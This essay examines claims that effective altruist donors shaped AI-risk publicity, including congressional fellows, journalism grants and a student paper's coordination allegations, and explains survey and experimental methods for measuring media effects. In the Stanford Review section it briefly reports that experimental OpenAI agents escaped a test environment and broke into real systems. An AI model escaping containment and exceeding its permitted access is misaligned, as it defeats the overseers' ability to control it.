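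The distraction hypothesis is more plausible for Congress, which has limited time for hearings. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that critics feared a focus on long-term risks would keep legislators from passing more immediate rules that would bind technology companies. One could test this hypothesis by comparing what legislators proposed before and after they took up extinction risk.

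Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) points out that Coefficient Giving spent about $150 million on global health and development in 2025, less than a third of what it spent on long-term and existential risks. It objects that the AI money mostly supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for other effective altruists. This may well be a bad use of money, but it is weak evidence that AI safety has taken money from AI ethics, because if Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, it would more likely spend the money on global health than on AI ethics.

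### Whether talk of extinction flatters AI companies

Critics argue that warnings about extinction may help AI companies attract customers and investors by making their products seem very powerful. The Pulitzer Center pays journalists to investigate what AI is doing to their communities. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it similarly accuses big technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media with grants.

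Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 seems to fit the critics' view, but it doesn't show that warnings about AI attract investors. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) says that the company's filing contained more than 90 pages of warnings to investors about its technology, including about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jacobin reports that Anthropic still listed at around $1.5 trillion. The warnings didn't put investors off, but companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

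Other companies behave as if alarm about AI hurts them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political committees backed by Meta and OpenAI had called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of holding back American progress. Companies don't usually pay to discredit publicity that they benefit from. The committees also claimed that the rules this community wants would favour Anthropic, so talk of extinction could still help Anthropic and hurt its rivals.

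The alarm may also have encouraged people to build AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that activists who wanted to slow AI down have so far only sped it up. This overlaps with Gebru's complaint about a race, though Landau-Taylor is not defending AI ethics. The argument concerns a few founders, engineers and investors, so a poll of the public could not test it.

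Some critics focus more on the motives of the people warning about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article, says that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Even if that is true of all of them, it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous or whether newspaper readers have stopped caring about biased software.

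### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) explains that by the "Doomer Industrial Complex" Sacks means a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires who have spent $1 billion turning people against AI. On this view, grants from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that autumn) paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.

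Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who, writing in Techdirt in 2024, had accused the movement of a "bait-and-switch" from global poverty to "AI doomerism". Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a halt to advanced AI. Much of their money comes from a few people, including Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. By Weiss-Blatt's count, these donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI.

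It is important that so few donors supply so much of the money, and effective altruists mostly don't dispute it. But money "to study or reduce" a risk pays for a lot besides publicity. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded technical research on AI alignment, and paying a mathematician's salary doesn't make the public more afraid of AI. To support Sacks's claim, someone would need to separate out what the donors spent on reaching the public. Compact magazine's *Misanthropic Altruism* gives a larger figure, $1.25 billion from six grantmakers aligned with the movement in 2025, but by Moore's count about half of the movement's giving that year went to global health.

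As evidence that the campaign worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in many other ways, including press freedom and economic growth. A better test would compare Americans with people in other rich democracies where these donors have spent very little. If those people distrust AI just as much, the grants can't be the main reason for Americans' distrust.

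Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, made a simpler objection to Roytburg. He said that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job losses, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If donors had manufactured the public's fears, people should fear the same things the donors do. This counts equally against the distraction hypothesis, because people who worry about bias and job losses have not been distracted from them. However, Adelstein gave no figures, and people can worry about several things at once.

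Weiss-Blatt calls the network a "top down" movement, and Adelstein calls it "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) suggests how it could have great influence without anyone being in charge. Rao, a blogger who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, thinks that formal membership matters less than a shared way of thinking that people carry into foundations, research groups and AI companies. They might then make similar choices without consulting each other. This worries Rao even without central control, because Rao thinks the group is good at giving numerical probabilities but bad at doubting the assumptions behind them.

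### The fellows in Congress

The best-documented part of the critics' case concerns congressional staff. In October 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created". The fellows were already taking part in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI.

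Fortune (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading the Senate's work on AI with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and that each had a fellow working on AI or something closely related. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI systems, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Rounds and Young are Republicans, so this was not simply a scheme to staff Democratic offices, although later accounts have sometimes implied that it was.

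Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This objection holds even if every fellow is honest, because fellows, unlike a senator's other staff, owe their jobs to a foundation with views on the bill. Supporters see the programme as a way to get expertise into government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who has finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service.

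The fellows' placements and salaries are on record, but their influence on policy is inferred. Nobody has shown which clauses of which bills would have been different without them. Showing that would require drafts, emails or a comparison with similar offices that had no fellow. Critics also disagree about which way the fellows pushed. Sacks's allies use them as evidence of a plot against the AI industry, whereas Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) used Politico's story to argue that the network was winning policies that favour Silicon Valley.

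### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, extended the accusation to that summer's campaign for slower AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown.

On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into real systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support.

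Wang then traces the nonprofits' links to effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Anthropic through another group. Anthropic is also among the top sources of campaign donations to Lieu, a Democrat, and to Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced an AI bill on the same day.

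These links are real, but they don't prove everything in the headline. The Future Fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director at Longview. A forum account shows an interest in effective altruism, but it isn't evidence that anyone gave Hedley instructions. The accident at OpenAI was also real. Campaigners of every kind keep proposals ready to publish when the news makes people listen, so a letter a week after an accident is what one would expect from ordinary lobbying. To show premeditation, Wang would need evidence such as messages in which the organisers, the companies and the legislators agreed on a plan.

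The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a similar argument about Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI companies were gambling with everyone's survival. Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that news reports presented Coxon as a programmer alarmed by his own work, but that he had belonged to an organised group of AI "doomers" before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, reporters left out something readers would have wanted to know. That wouldn't make the resignation a stunt, and Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

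Some of these investigations rely almost entirely on guilt by association. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to a "censorship industry", partly because some of them used to work on disinformation. It also mentions that the head of METR, a group that tests AI models, has argued for open borders. That position has no bearing on the quality of METR's tests, though it may matter to voters.

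Effective altruists sometimes coordinate publicity, often openly, as with the pre-order campaign for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the movement's harshest critics on the left, describes a less public side of the book's promotion. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) says that rich backers gave MacAskill a budget of $10 million to promote the book, and that one of several publicity firms charged $12,000 a month. Torres's source was a whistleblower at one of the firms. The $10 million was apparently a ceiling, and a firm at that rate would cost only $144,000 a year, so the actual spending may have been far lower, though even $1 million would be a lot for a philosophy book.

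### Who pays for AI journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, trains reporters and pays them to work at news organisations. Its one-year programme consists of three months of training and nine months in a newsroom. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* (2026) advertises salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian, NBC News and The Verge have taken fellows.

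Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the centre since 2022, 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn. In October 2026 the centre announced that it would spend $10 million by the end of 2027, much of it on grants to whole newsrooms. According to Abu-Fadel's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026), the first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 for NPR's reporting on power and influence.

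Crosson says there are two firewalls, one between the donors and the centre and another between the centre and the newsrooms. The centre names everyone who gives it more than $10,000, and it asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose, a host of *Machine Gods*, said the centre had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with his co-host's newsletter.

OpenAI objected in autumn 2025, after NBC News reported that the company had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) describes OpenAI as complaining more about who had paid for the story than about the story itself. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the article. NBC quietly added a disclosure. The institute's recorded $150,000 is well under 1% of Tarbell's funding, but NBC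 should have told readers about it from the start.

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows, though none would speak on the record. An executive at another outlet that had worked with the centre said that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani found the fellows' work interesting and noted that some of it was positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, but still thought that editors should hesitate to take on reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Tani's outlet, Semafor, had briefly employed a fellow but published none of the fellow's work.

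The strongest evidence for the critics comes from the Tarbell Center's appeal to donors. It said the organisation wanted to support 10,000 good stories about AI by 2030, and wanted AI to be covered at least as urgently as climate change. It listed journalists' scepticism about the risks as one reason newsrooms would fall short without support. Firewalls stop donors from dictating an article, but donors can still decide that newspapers should have more reporters on AI and relatively fewer on schools or courts. A donor who expects honest reporting on AI to be alarming therefore has a reason to fund more of it without dictating its content.

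Conservative outlets have also examined the journalism that the money funds. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* says that the centre's reporting grants average more than $7,600 an article. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the work of the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But its examples included chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. These are largely the present harms that AI ethics researchers say extinction stories crowd out, so at least in this programme, effective altruist money seems to be funding coverage that the distraction hypothesis predicts would suffer.

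The Examiner didn't count how many articles fell under each topic or compare the fellows with other reporters. A fair test would have readers code the topic and tone of AI stories by fellows and by their colleagues at the same newsrooms, with the bylines hidden. If the two sets looked alike, the money would be adding reporters without changing the slant.

Disclosure works better when an outlet states its views as well as its funding. Transformer, a publication inside the Tarbell Center, says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, that it believes AI might soon transform society and pose serious risks, and that its staff may not own shares in companies they cover. Vox's Future Perfect section, which reports on many of effective altruism's causes, had a more embarrassing connection to disclose when FTX collapsed. It told readers that Bankman-Fried's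 family foundation had awarded it a grant for a reporting project, which it had put on hold.

People also move between journalism and the organizations that fund it. Naina Bajekal, who wrote TIME's 2022 cover story on MacAskill and later became the magazine's executive editor, now runs communications at Coefficient Giving. She told Tani that the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions. Nothing suggests otherwise, but such moves make it easier for critics to treat favorable coverage as paid for.

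AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI has supported local news, and in September 2026 it announced programmes with two American journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026). In *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), Axios disclosed that OpenAI was helping to pay for Axios's expansion into several cities. Anyone who thinks Tarbell's money taints coverage of AI should worry at least as much about money from the companies that reporters are supposed to investigate.

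### The complaint from within AI safety

Williams's article, which argues that effective altruists are too close to AI companies to stop them, came out in the magazine AI Frontiers on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn and the foundation that Moskovitz finances also account for about 97% of the recorded funding of the Tarbell Center, whose fellows cover the company. The two men may no longer own the shares, and fellows have criticised Anthropic, but the connection deserves disclosure at least as much as the Future of Life Institute's $150,000 does.

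The listing could make this conflict of interest much larger. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Torres expects billions of dollars to reach effective altruist causes. Groups that depend on those gifts would lose money if governments stopped Anthropic from building more powerful systems, even if nobody at the company asked them for anything.

Sacks and Williams are therefore describing many of the same donors in opposite terms. Sacks says they are trying to strangle the AI industry, and Williams says they are too comfortable with it. The political committees' theory, that the donors want rules that hurt everyone except Anthropic, would reconcile the two views. If the donors' groups support bills that would hurt Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, that would be evidence against the theory.

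### Where the views part

Much of the argument over publicity, inside and outside the movement, comes down to four factual questions.

- **Does the coverage reach people?** MIRI's plan and Sacks's accusation both need a large audience. If hardly anyone has heard of effective altruism, neither flattering profiles nor scandals can have done much to its standing with the general public, though they may have mattered a great deal to officials and donors.

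- **Does it change what they think?** MIRI hopes that warnings will make people demand strict laws. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same warnings will make them care less about present harms, and Sacks thinks that the warnings created distrust where there would have been little. All three would be wrong if people mostly form their opinions of AI by using it, or by watching what it does to their jobs.

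- **Does a discredited messenger harm the message?** Those who want to separate AI safety from effective altruism think so, and critics who publicise the movement's donors seem to agree. But people may worry about AI without knowing or caring who first warned them.

- **Does a political attack help or hurt its target?** The Trump administration's attacks in September 2026 could turn its supporters against AI safety, or they could introduce the subject to people who had never thought about it. Forlini reports that critics accuse the administration of a distraction of its own, from the public's growing concern about AI.

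## How the effect of news coverage on a movement is measured

The effect of news coverage is the difference between what people now know, think and do and what they would have known, thought and done without it. Researchers cannot observe a world in which FTX collapsed and newspapers never mentioned effective altruism, so they use a comparison group instead, such as the same public a month earlier, readers of a different article, or residents of the next town. Most disputes about media effects are about whether the comparison group is a good enough substitute.

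### Asking people what they have heard of

An awareness survey shows people a list of names and asks which ones they recognise. Many people tick things they have never come across, which survey researchers call overclaiming. A few may want to look well informed, but others are honestly mistaken. Anyone who knows the words "effective" and "altruism" can easily feel they have seen the phrase before.

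Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, a survey of American adults that Open Philanthropy funded, included several checks for unreliable answers. Between July and September 2024, 8,034 members of online panels started the survey without knowing its topic. Rethink Priorities dropped those who quit or failed simple attention checks, then suspected bots, duplicates and frauds. It also dropped people who repeatedly failed to recognise things nearly everyone knows, or who repeatedly claimed to recognise things that don't exist. That left 4,890 people. People who volunteer for online panels aren't typical Americans, so the researchers used a statistical model to adjust the answers for age, sex, education, income, race, party and region.

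Rethink Priorities estimated that 12% of adults would tick "effective altruism" on a list of terms, but that 8% would tick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term it had made up. Respondents who ticked effective altruism were then asked whether they had at least a basic understanding of it. Those who said yes had to explain it, and copied definitions didn't count. A trained coder and an AI model, Claude Sonnet, both judged the explanations, and the researchers reviewed any on which they disagreed.

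An explanation met the "permissive" standard if it alluded to some of the movement's core ideas. To meet the "stringent" standard, it had to refer unmistakably to one of those ideas, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement.

| What people do | Out of 1,000 American adults |
|---|---|
| Tick "effective altruism" | 120 |
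| Tick the invented "Globally Neutral Advocacy" | 80 |
| Explain effective altruism well enough for the permissive standard | 10 to 20 |
| Explain it well enough for the stringent standard | fewer than 10 |

So of every 120 people who claim to have heard of effective altruism, at least 100 don't show that they have.

People don't falsely recognise every unfamiliar name at the same rate, so subtracting the fake term's 8% from effective altruism's 12% is unreliable. Subtraction would take much less work than using the explanations, but it gives 4%, at least twice the permissive estimate. It would also imply that minus 3% of Americans have heard of "longtermism", which got 5%. Jim Spacer, an invented person, got only about 2%, a quarter of the rate for the invented term. If 1.5% of adults really know effective altruism, the other 10.5 points are false ticks, which is more than the fake term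 received.

Survey respondents sometimes say they recognise a name because they confuse it with a similar one. The Humane League, an animal charity, seemed to be the best known of the charities close to effective altruism. Readers commenting on *Pulse 2024*, a summary of the results, suspected that respondents were thinking of the Humane Society or the pop group The Human League. Rethink Priorities agreed that respondents had likely confused it with the Humane Society. Adding invented names to the survey would not show how often this happens, because the mistake depends on a real name that sounds similar.

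Asking people to explain a term in writing can undercount those who have heard of it. Someone who read an article about effective altruism two years ago may recognise the name but have forgotten what it means, or may not feel like typing an answer. The share of Americans who have come across the phrase could therefore be well above 2%. For most purposes this hardly matters, since people who can't say anything about a movement are unlikely to join it or vote against it.

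Surveys can use multiple-choice questions to check whether people who say they know an organization can identify what it does. About 1% of adults claimed to know 80,000 Hours, and fewer picked the right description of it. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark than written answers, but if there are four options, about a quarter of the people who guess will be right.

### How large a survey has to be

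Rare traits are hard to measure by survey because even a low error rate among the many people without the trait can produce a large share of the positive answers. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, give the example of a survey of 19,500 American citizens and 500 non-citizens. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong citizenship box, about 19 citizens are counted as non-citizens. About 13 of them will have voted, so non-citizens will appear to vote even if none do. Other researchers had concluded from a real survey that non-citizens were voting, but Ansolabehere and colleagues found no valid 2010 votes among the 85 people who had said they were non-citizens in both 2010 and 2012.

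A survey answer is poor evidence for anything very rare. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) describes a large American study in which 45 of the 5,340 women who had been pregnant reported a virgin pregnancy. That is 0.8%, in the same range as the stringent estimate for effective altruism.

Even with perfect answers, a survey needs a lot of people to detect a change in something rare. Suppose verified awareness of effective altruism doubles from 1% to 2%, and a researcher surveys one random sample before the change and another after it. The usual formula for the number of people in each sample is:

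n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is awareness before and p₂ is awareness after. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The part in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and dividing it by 0.01² gives 295. Multiplying 295 by 7.85 gives about 2,320 people in each survey.

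If the share of people who know of effective altruism rose from 1% to 2%, polls of 1,000 people before and after the rise would find about 10 people who knew of it the first time and 20 the second. The polls would have only a 45% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 1.2%, would take about 43,000 people in each survey. Surveys that have to adjust an unrepresentative sample usually need even more.

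Overclaiming makes this worse. If 1% of adults know effective altruism and 12% claim to, then about 11% of those who don't know it say they do. When true awareness doubles to 2%, claimed awareness rises only from 12% to 12.9%. Detecting that rise would take about 21,600 people per survey, more than nine times as many as when respondents have to explain what effective altruism is. Asking for explanations is therefore worthwhile even for someone who only wants to measure the trend.

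One percent of American adults is more than two and a half million people. If news coverage introduced a million Americans to effective altruism, a hundred times the high estimate of the movement's size in 2019, two surveys as large as Pulse would more likely than not fail to detect the increase.

### Why a damaged reputation can go unnoticed

Only people who know a movement can change their opinion of it. Pulse had 4,890 respondents, but only 73 met either standard of awareness, and 39 of those met the stringent one. Suppose 60% of people who know effective altruism like it, and a scandal cuts this to 50%. To have a good chance of detecting the fall, a researcher would need about 385 people who know the movement in each of two surveys, one before the scandal and one after. If 1.5% of adults know it, each survey would have to question about 26,000 adults. With 73 such people in each survey,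 the researcher would have a good chance of detecting a fall only if the share who like the movement dropped to about 37% or lower.

A small survey that finds "no significant change" in the movement's reputation may have had little chance of detecting one. The margin of error is much more informative. If 39 respondents split about evenly on a question, it is roughly 16 percentage points either way.

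The definition of awareness can also affect the measured reputation. One commenter on *Pulse 2024* noticed that people in the stringent group liked effective altruism less than people in the permissive group, and concluded that knowing more about it makes people like it less. Rethink Priorities replied that the standards measure how sure the coders were that someone had come across the movement, not how much that person understood. Mentioning FTX was enough to meet the stringent standard, even if the person had heard only of the scandal. All nine people who mentioned FTX disliked effective altruism.

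A movement's reputation is easier to measure among people who are likely to have heard of it. Rethink Priorities' work at elite American universities suggests that average awareness of effective altruism there could be over 10%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only about 200 students in each survey. But favorable opinions among students are weak evidence of what senators or pensioners think of the movement.

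### Polls before and after an event

The obvious way to measure how a scandal or a famous article affected public opinion is to ask people the same questions before and after it. Both polls need to use the same wording and find respondents in the same way, since a change in either can look like a change in opinion. The researcher has to run the first poll before knowing that anything will happen, which is why regular polls are so useful.

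When an event happens during a survey, political scientists can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, discusses when this works. The event has to be a surprise, because people who see it coming may change their minds early. The two groups must also be alike, and nothing else that could affect their answers can have happened at the same time.

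People who answer a survey early may well differ from people who answer late. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that survey firms may work through a country region by region. If a scandal breaks as interviewers move from the cities to the countryside, differences between city and country people will look like an effect of the scandal. News can also change who is willing to answer. After FTX collapsed, an embarrassed effective altruist might have skipped a survey about charity.

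The effects of events that happen close together are hard to separate, which is a particular problem for this subject. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Polls taken that October and the following January would show the combined effect of a scandal about the movement's most famous donor and the public's first real encounter with a capable chatbot. In September 2026, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism while the heads of AI companies were issuing their own warnings and Jacob Coxon was resigning from Anthropic.

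The longer the gap between polls, the harder it is to tell which events changed people's opinions. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and society, and asked again in summer 2024. The share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 19%. Rethink Priorities mentions both coverage of AI's dangers and people's own use of AI as possible reasons.

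Researchers can rule out some rival explanations by asking about something the event should not have affected. Suppose that after a scandal at one charity, its approval falls by eight points, while approval of other charities falls by five. A recession may have lowered people's opinion of charities in general, in which case the scandal accounts for only about three points. But if the scandal also hurt the other charities, this comparison understates the damage.

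### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns each respondent to read, for example, an article about extinction from AI, one about biased hiring software, or one about gardening. Everyone then answers the same questions. With enough respondents, the groups will be alike in age, politics and temperament before they read anything, so a difference in their answers must come from the reading or from chance. It can't be explained by editors following public opinion or by anxious people choosing the alarming article.

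This makes survey experiments the best test of claims about how a message affects its readers, including the distraction hypothesis. They are also cheap and work for obscure topics. For example, a researcher testing whether effective altruists' support hurts an AI proposal can first explain to respondents who effective altruists are. But the result then applies to people who have just been given that explanation, which most voters will never get.

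Respondents in survey experiments also read articles they would have scrolled past at home. If only one person in fifty would open the article, a five-point effect among respondents shrinks to a tenth of a point across the whole population. The people who do open it may already agree with it. Some respondents can guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly.

The effect may also fade. Most people answer within minutes of reading the article, before a friend or another newspaper can contradict it. Researchers can test for this by questioning the same people again weeks later, but that costs more and some of them drop out.

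An effect that fades can still matter if the coverage continues. As a hypothetical example, suppose one article raises support for an AI law by six points and the effect halves each week. After three weeks, less than one point is left. But if people read a similar article every week and the effects add up, the increase in support would approach twelve points just after each article and six points just before the next. An experiment with one article can't show whether effects add up like this or whether readers lose interest after the second article.

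### Natural experiments

Outside an experiment, people choose their news. In 2000, 37.5% of people who had recently watched Fox News called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. Watching the channel may have made people more Republican, or Republicans may have preferred the channel. Editors also try to print what readers care about, so coverage often follows opinion. If public worry about AI rises along with the number of stories about AI risk, either could be causing the other.

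A natural experiment avoids this problem if something unrelated to people's opinions determines who sees the news. King (2018) gives an example in lecture slides of a new television tower whose signal can't reach homes behind a hill. People on both sides of the hill are probably much alike, but only those on the tower's side can watch.

In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used the uneven spread of Fox News across the United States to measure its effect on voting. The channel started in October 1996, and local cable companies, which had limited room for channels, added it at different times. By November 2000 it was available in 20% of towns with cable, often while a neighboring town didn't have it. DellaVigna and Kaplan collected election results for 9,256 towns in 28 states and compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns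 with and without Fox News.

DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns in the same congressional district or county, adjusting for their populations and cable systems, and found that towns with Fox News shifted towards the Republicans by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more than towns without it. That comes to about 200,000 votes nationwide, and would be more than 10,000 in Florida, which George W. Bush officially won by 537. The adjustments mattered because the channel had mostly gone to towns with large cable systems and to particular parts of the country. In a simple comparison of all the towns, those with Fox News moved slightly less towards the Republicans than the others did, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

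DellaVigna and Kaplan tested whether the towns with Fox News were already becoming more Republican before the channel arrived. Between 1988 and 1992, and between 1992 and 1996, the vote in towns that would have Fox News by 2000 changed no differently from the vote in comparable towns that would not. The Republican share also rose by about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News didn't cover directly, so viewers seem to have changed their general politics as well as their opinion of Bush.

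An early draft of the study found no effect. It counted small towns as heavily as large ones, left out four states and included more than 500 towns with doubtful data. DellaVigna and Kaplan had good reasons to change these choices, and the placebo tests support their later result. Still, the half-point effect depends on sensible but debatable choices, so it is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

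The half-point effect is an average over whole towns, where most people didn't watch Fox News. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore calculated a persuasion rate: among viewers not already voting Republican, the share whom the channel convinced to do so. In the comparison within counties, having Fox News on cable raised the Republican vote by 0.69 points and the channel's audience by an estimated 8.6% of the population. Dividing 0.69 by 8.6 gives 8%, and adjusting for turnout hardly changes this. The comparison within congressional districts gives about 3%.

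These figures count anyone who remembered watching in the past week. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour raises the persuasion rate to between 12% and 28%, because the same change in votes is attributed to a smaller audience. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure how much a channel affected an election while remaining very unsure how persuasive it was.

The same arithmetic applies to articles about AI. If a story reaches 2% of adults and changes the minds of 8% of them, national opinion moves by 0.16 percentage points. On a question that divides the public evenly, detecting that change would take two polls of about 1.5 million people each. A lack of movement in national polls therefore doesn't show that individual stories have no effect on their readers.

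Natural experiments on coverage of effective altruism are hard to find, because chance did not determine which towns received the news. Researchers could compare places where the local paper reprinted a story, such as the 2013 profile of Jason Trigg, with similar places where it didn't. But the editors who reprinted it may have known that their readers would be interested, so any difference in awareness could reflect that existing interest rather than the story.

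### Field experiments

Field experiments combine random assignment with ordinary life. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe one by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, who gave a random group of people free subscriptions to the Washington Post before a 2005 election for governor. Participants were free to ignore the paper, as real subscribers are. The Democratic candidate's share was 36.3% among people offered the newspaper and 29.1% in the control group. The study had only 1,011 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

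Randomising what news outlets publish is harder. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent almost five years persuading outlets to let them do it. Forty-eight outlets, most of them small, took part in the trial runs or the main experiment. The main experiment included The Nation, Ms. Magazine and The Progressive.

In each round, King and colleagues chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion, and two to five outlets volunteered to work on it together. The outlets picked a specific subject and wrote roughly one article each, avoiding breaking news. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news on the topic, so they would not have run an immigration experiment around a presidential speech on immigration, for example. A coin flip determined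 which week the outlets would publish the articles. In the other week, they published their usual coverage.

Because a coin flip decided which of two weeks got the extra articles, their timing couldn't follow public interest. Unpredicted events were equally likely to fall in either week, so their effects would tend to cancel out over many rounds. King and colleagues ran 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. The outlets published an average of 10.7 articles on the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.7 in the comparison weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of about three extra articles.

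Those three articles increased Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts, on the first day. The effect had gone by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 additional posts. King and colleagues describe this as an increase of 62.7%, but that figure compares a week of extra posts with the normal number for one day. Compared with a normal week, the increase was 10.4%. More people took part, so the increase did not come only from the same people posting more often. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for men and women.

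The balance of opinion in the posts shifted by about 2.3 percentage points towards the position of the articles. The evidence for this shift is weaker, because King and colleagues hadn't planned enough rounds to measure it precisely, and it was statistically significant only when they combined five or six days of data. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed with the articles may have become more likely to say so.

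King and colleagues kept adding rounds until their main results passed the usual statistical test. Without safeguards, this produces false findings, because researchers who check often enough will eventually see a result pass by chance. King and colleagues therefore required the results to pass at three successive sample sizes. They also simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect to see how often their rule would have produced a false finding.

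The experiment by King and colleagues is strong evidence that news coverage can set the agenda, at least for a few days among people who post about politics. It is less clear whether coverage of AI has the same effect, because AI wasn't among the eleven subjects, the researchers deliberately chose quiet weeks, and many of the outlets were on the left. Large newspapers may have much bigger effects. Posts about water issues more than tripled for a day after the New York Times reported on fracking and drinking water, but King and colleagues picked out that one story afterwards, and its timing wasn't randomized.

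The Tarbell Center, which pays for reporters at many newsrooms, would be well placed to run a version of the experiment for AI. Editors could prepare features about AI risk that can be held for a week, then choose at random which of two consecutive weeks to publish them in. Researchers could then compare posts, searches and visits to AI safety groups' websites between the two weeks. The newsrooms would keep control of the articles, as they did in the original experiment, but would have to decide how much to tell readers about the experiment.

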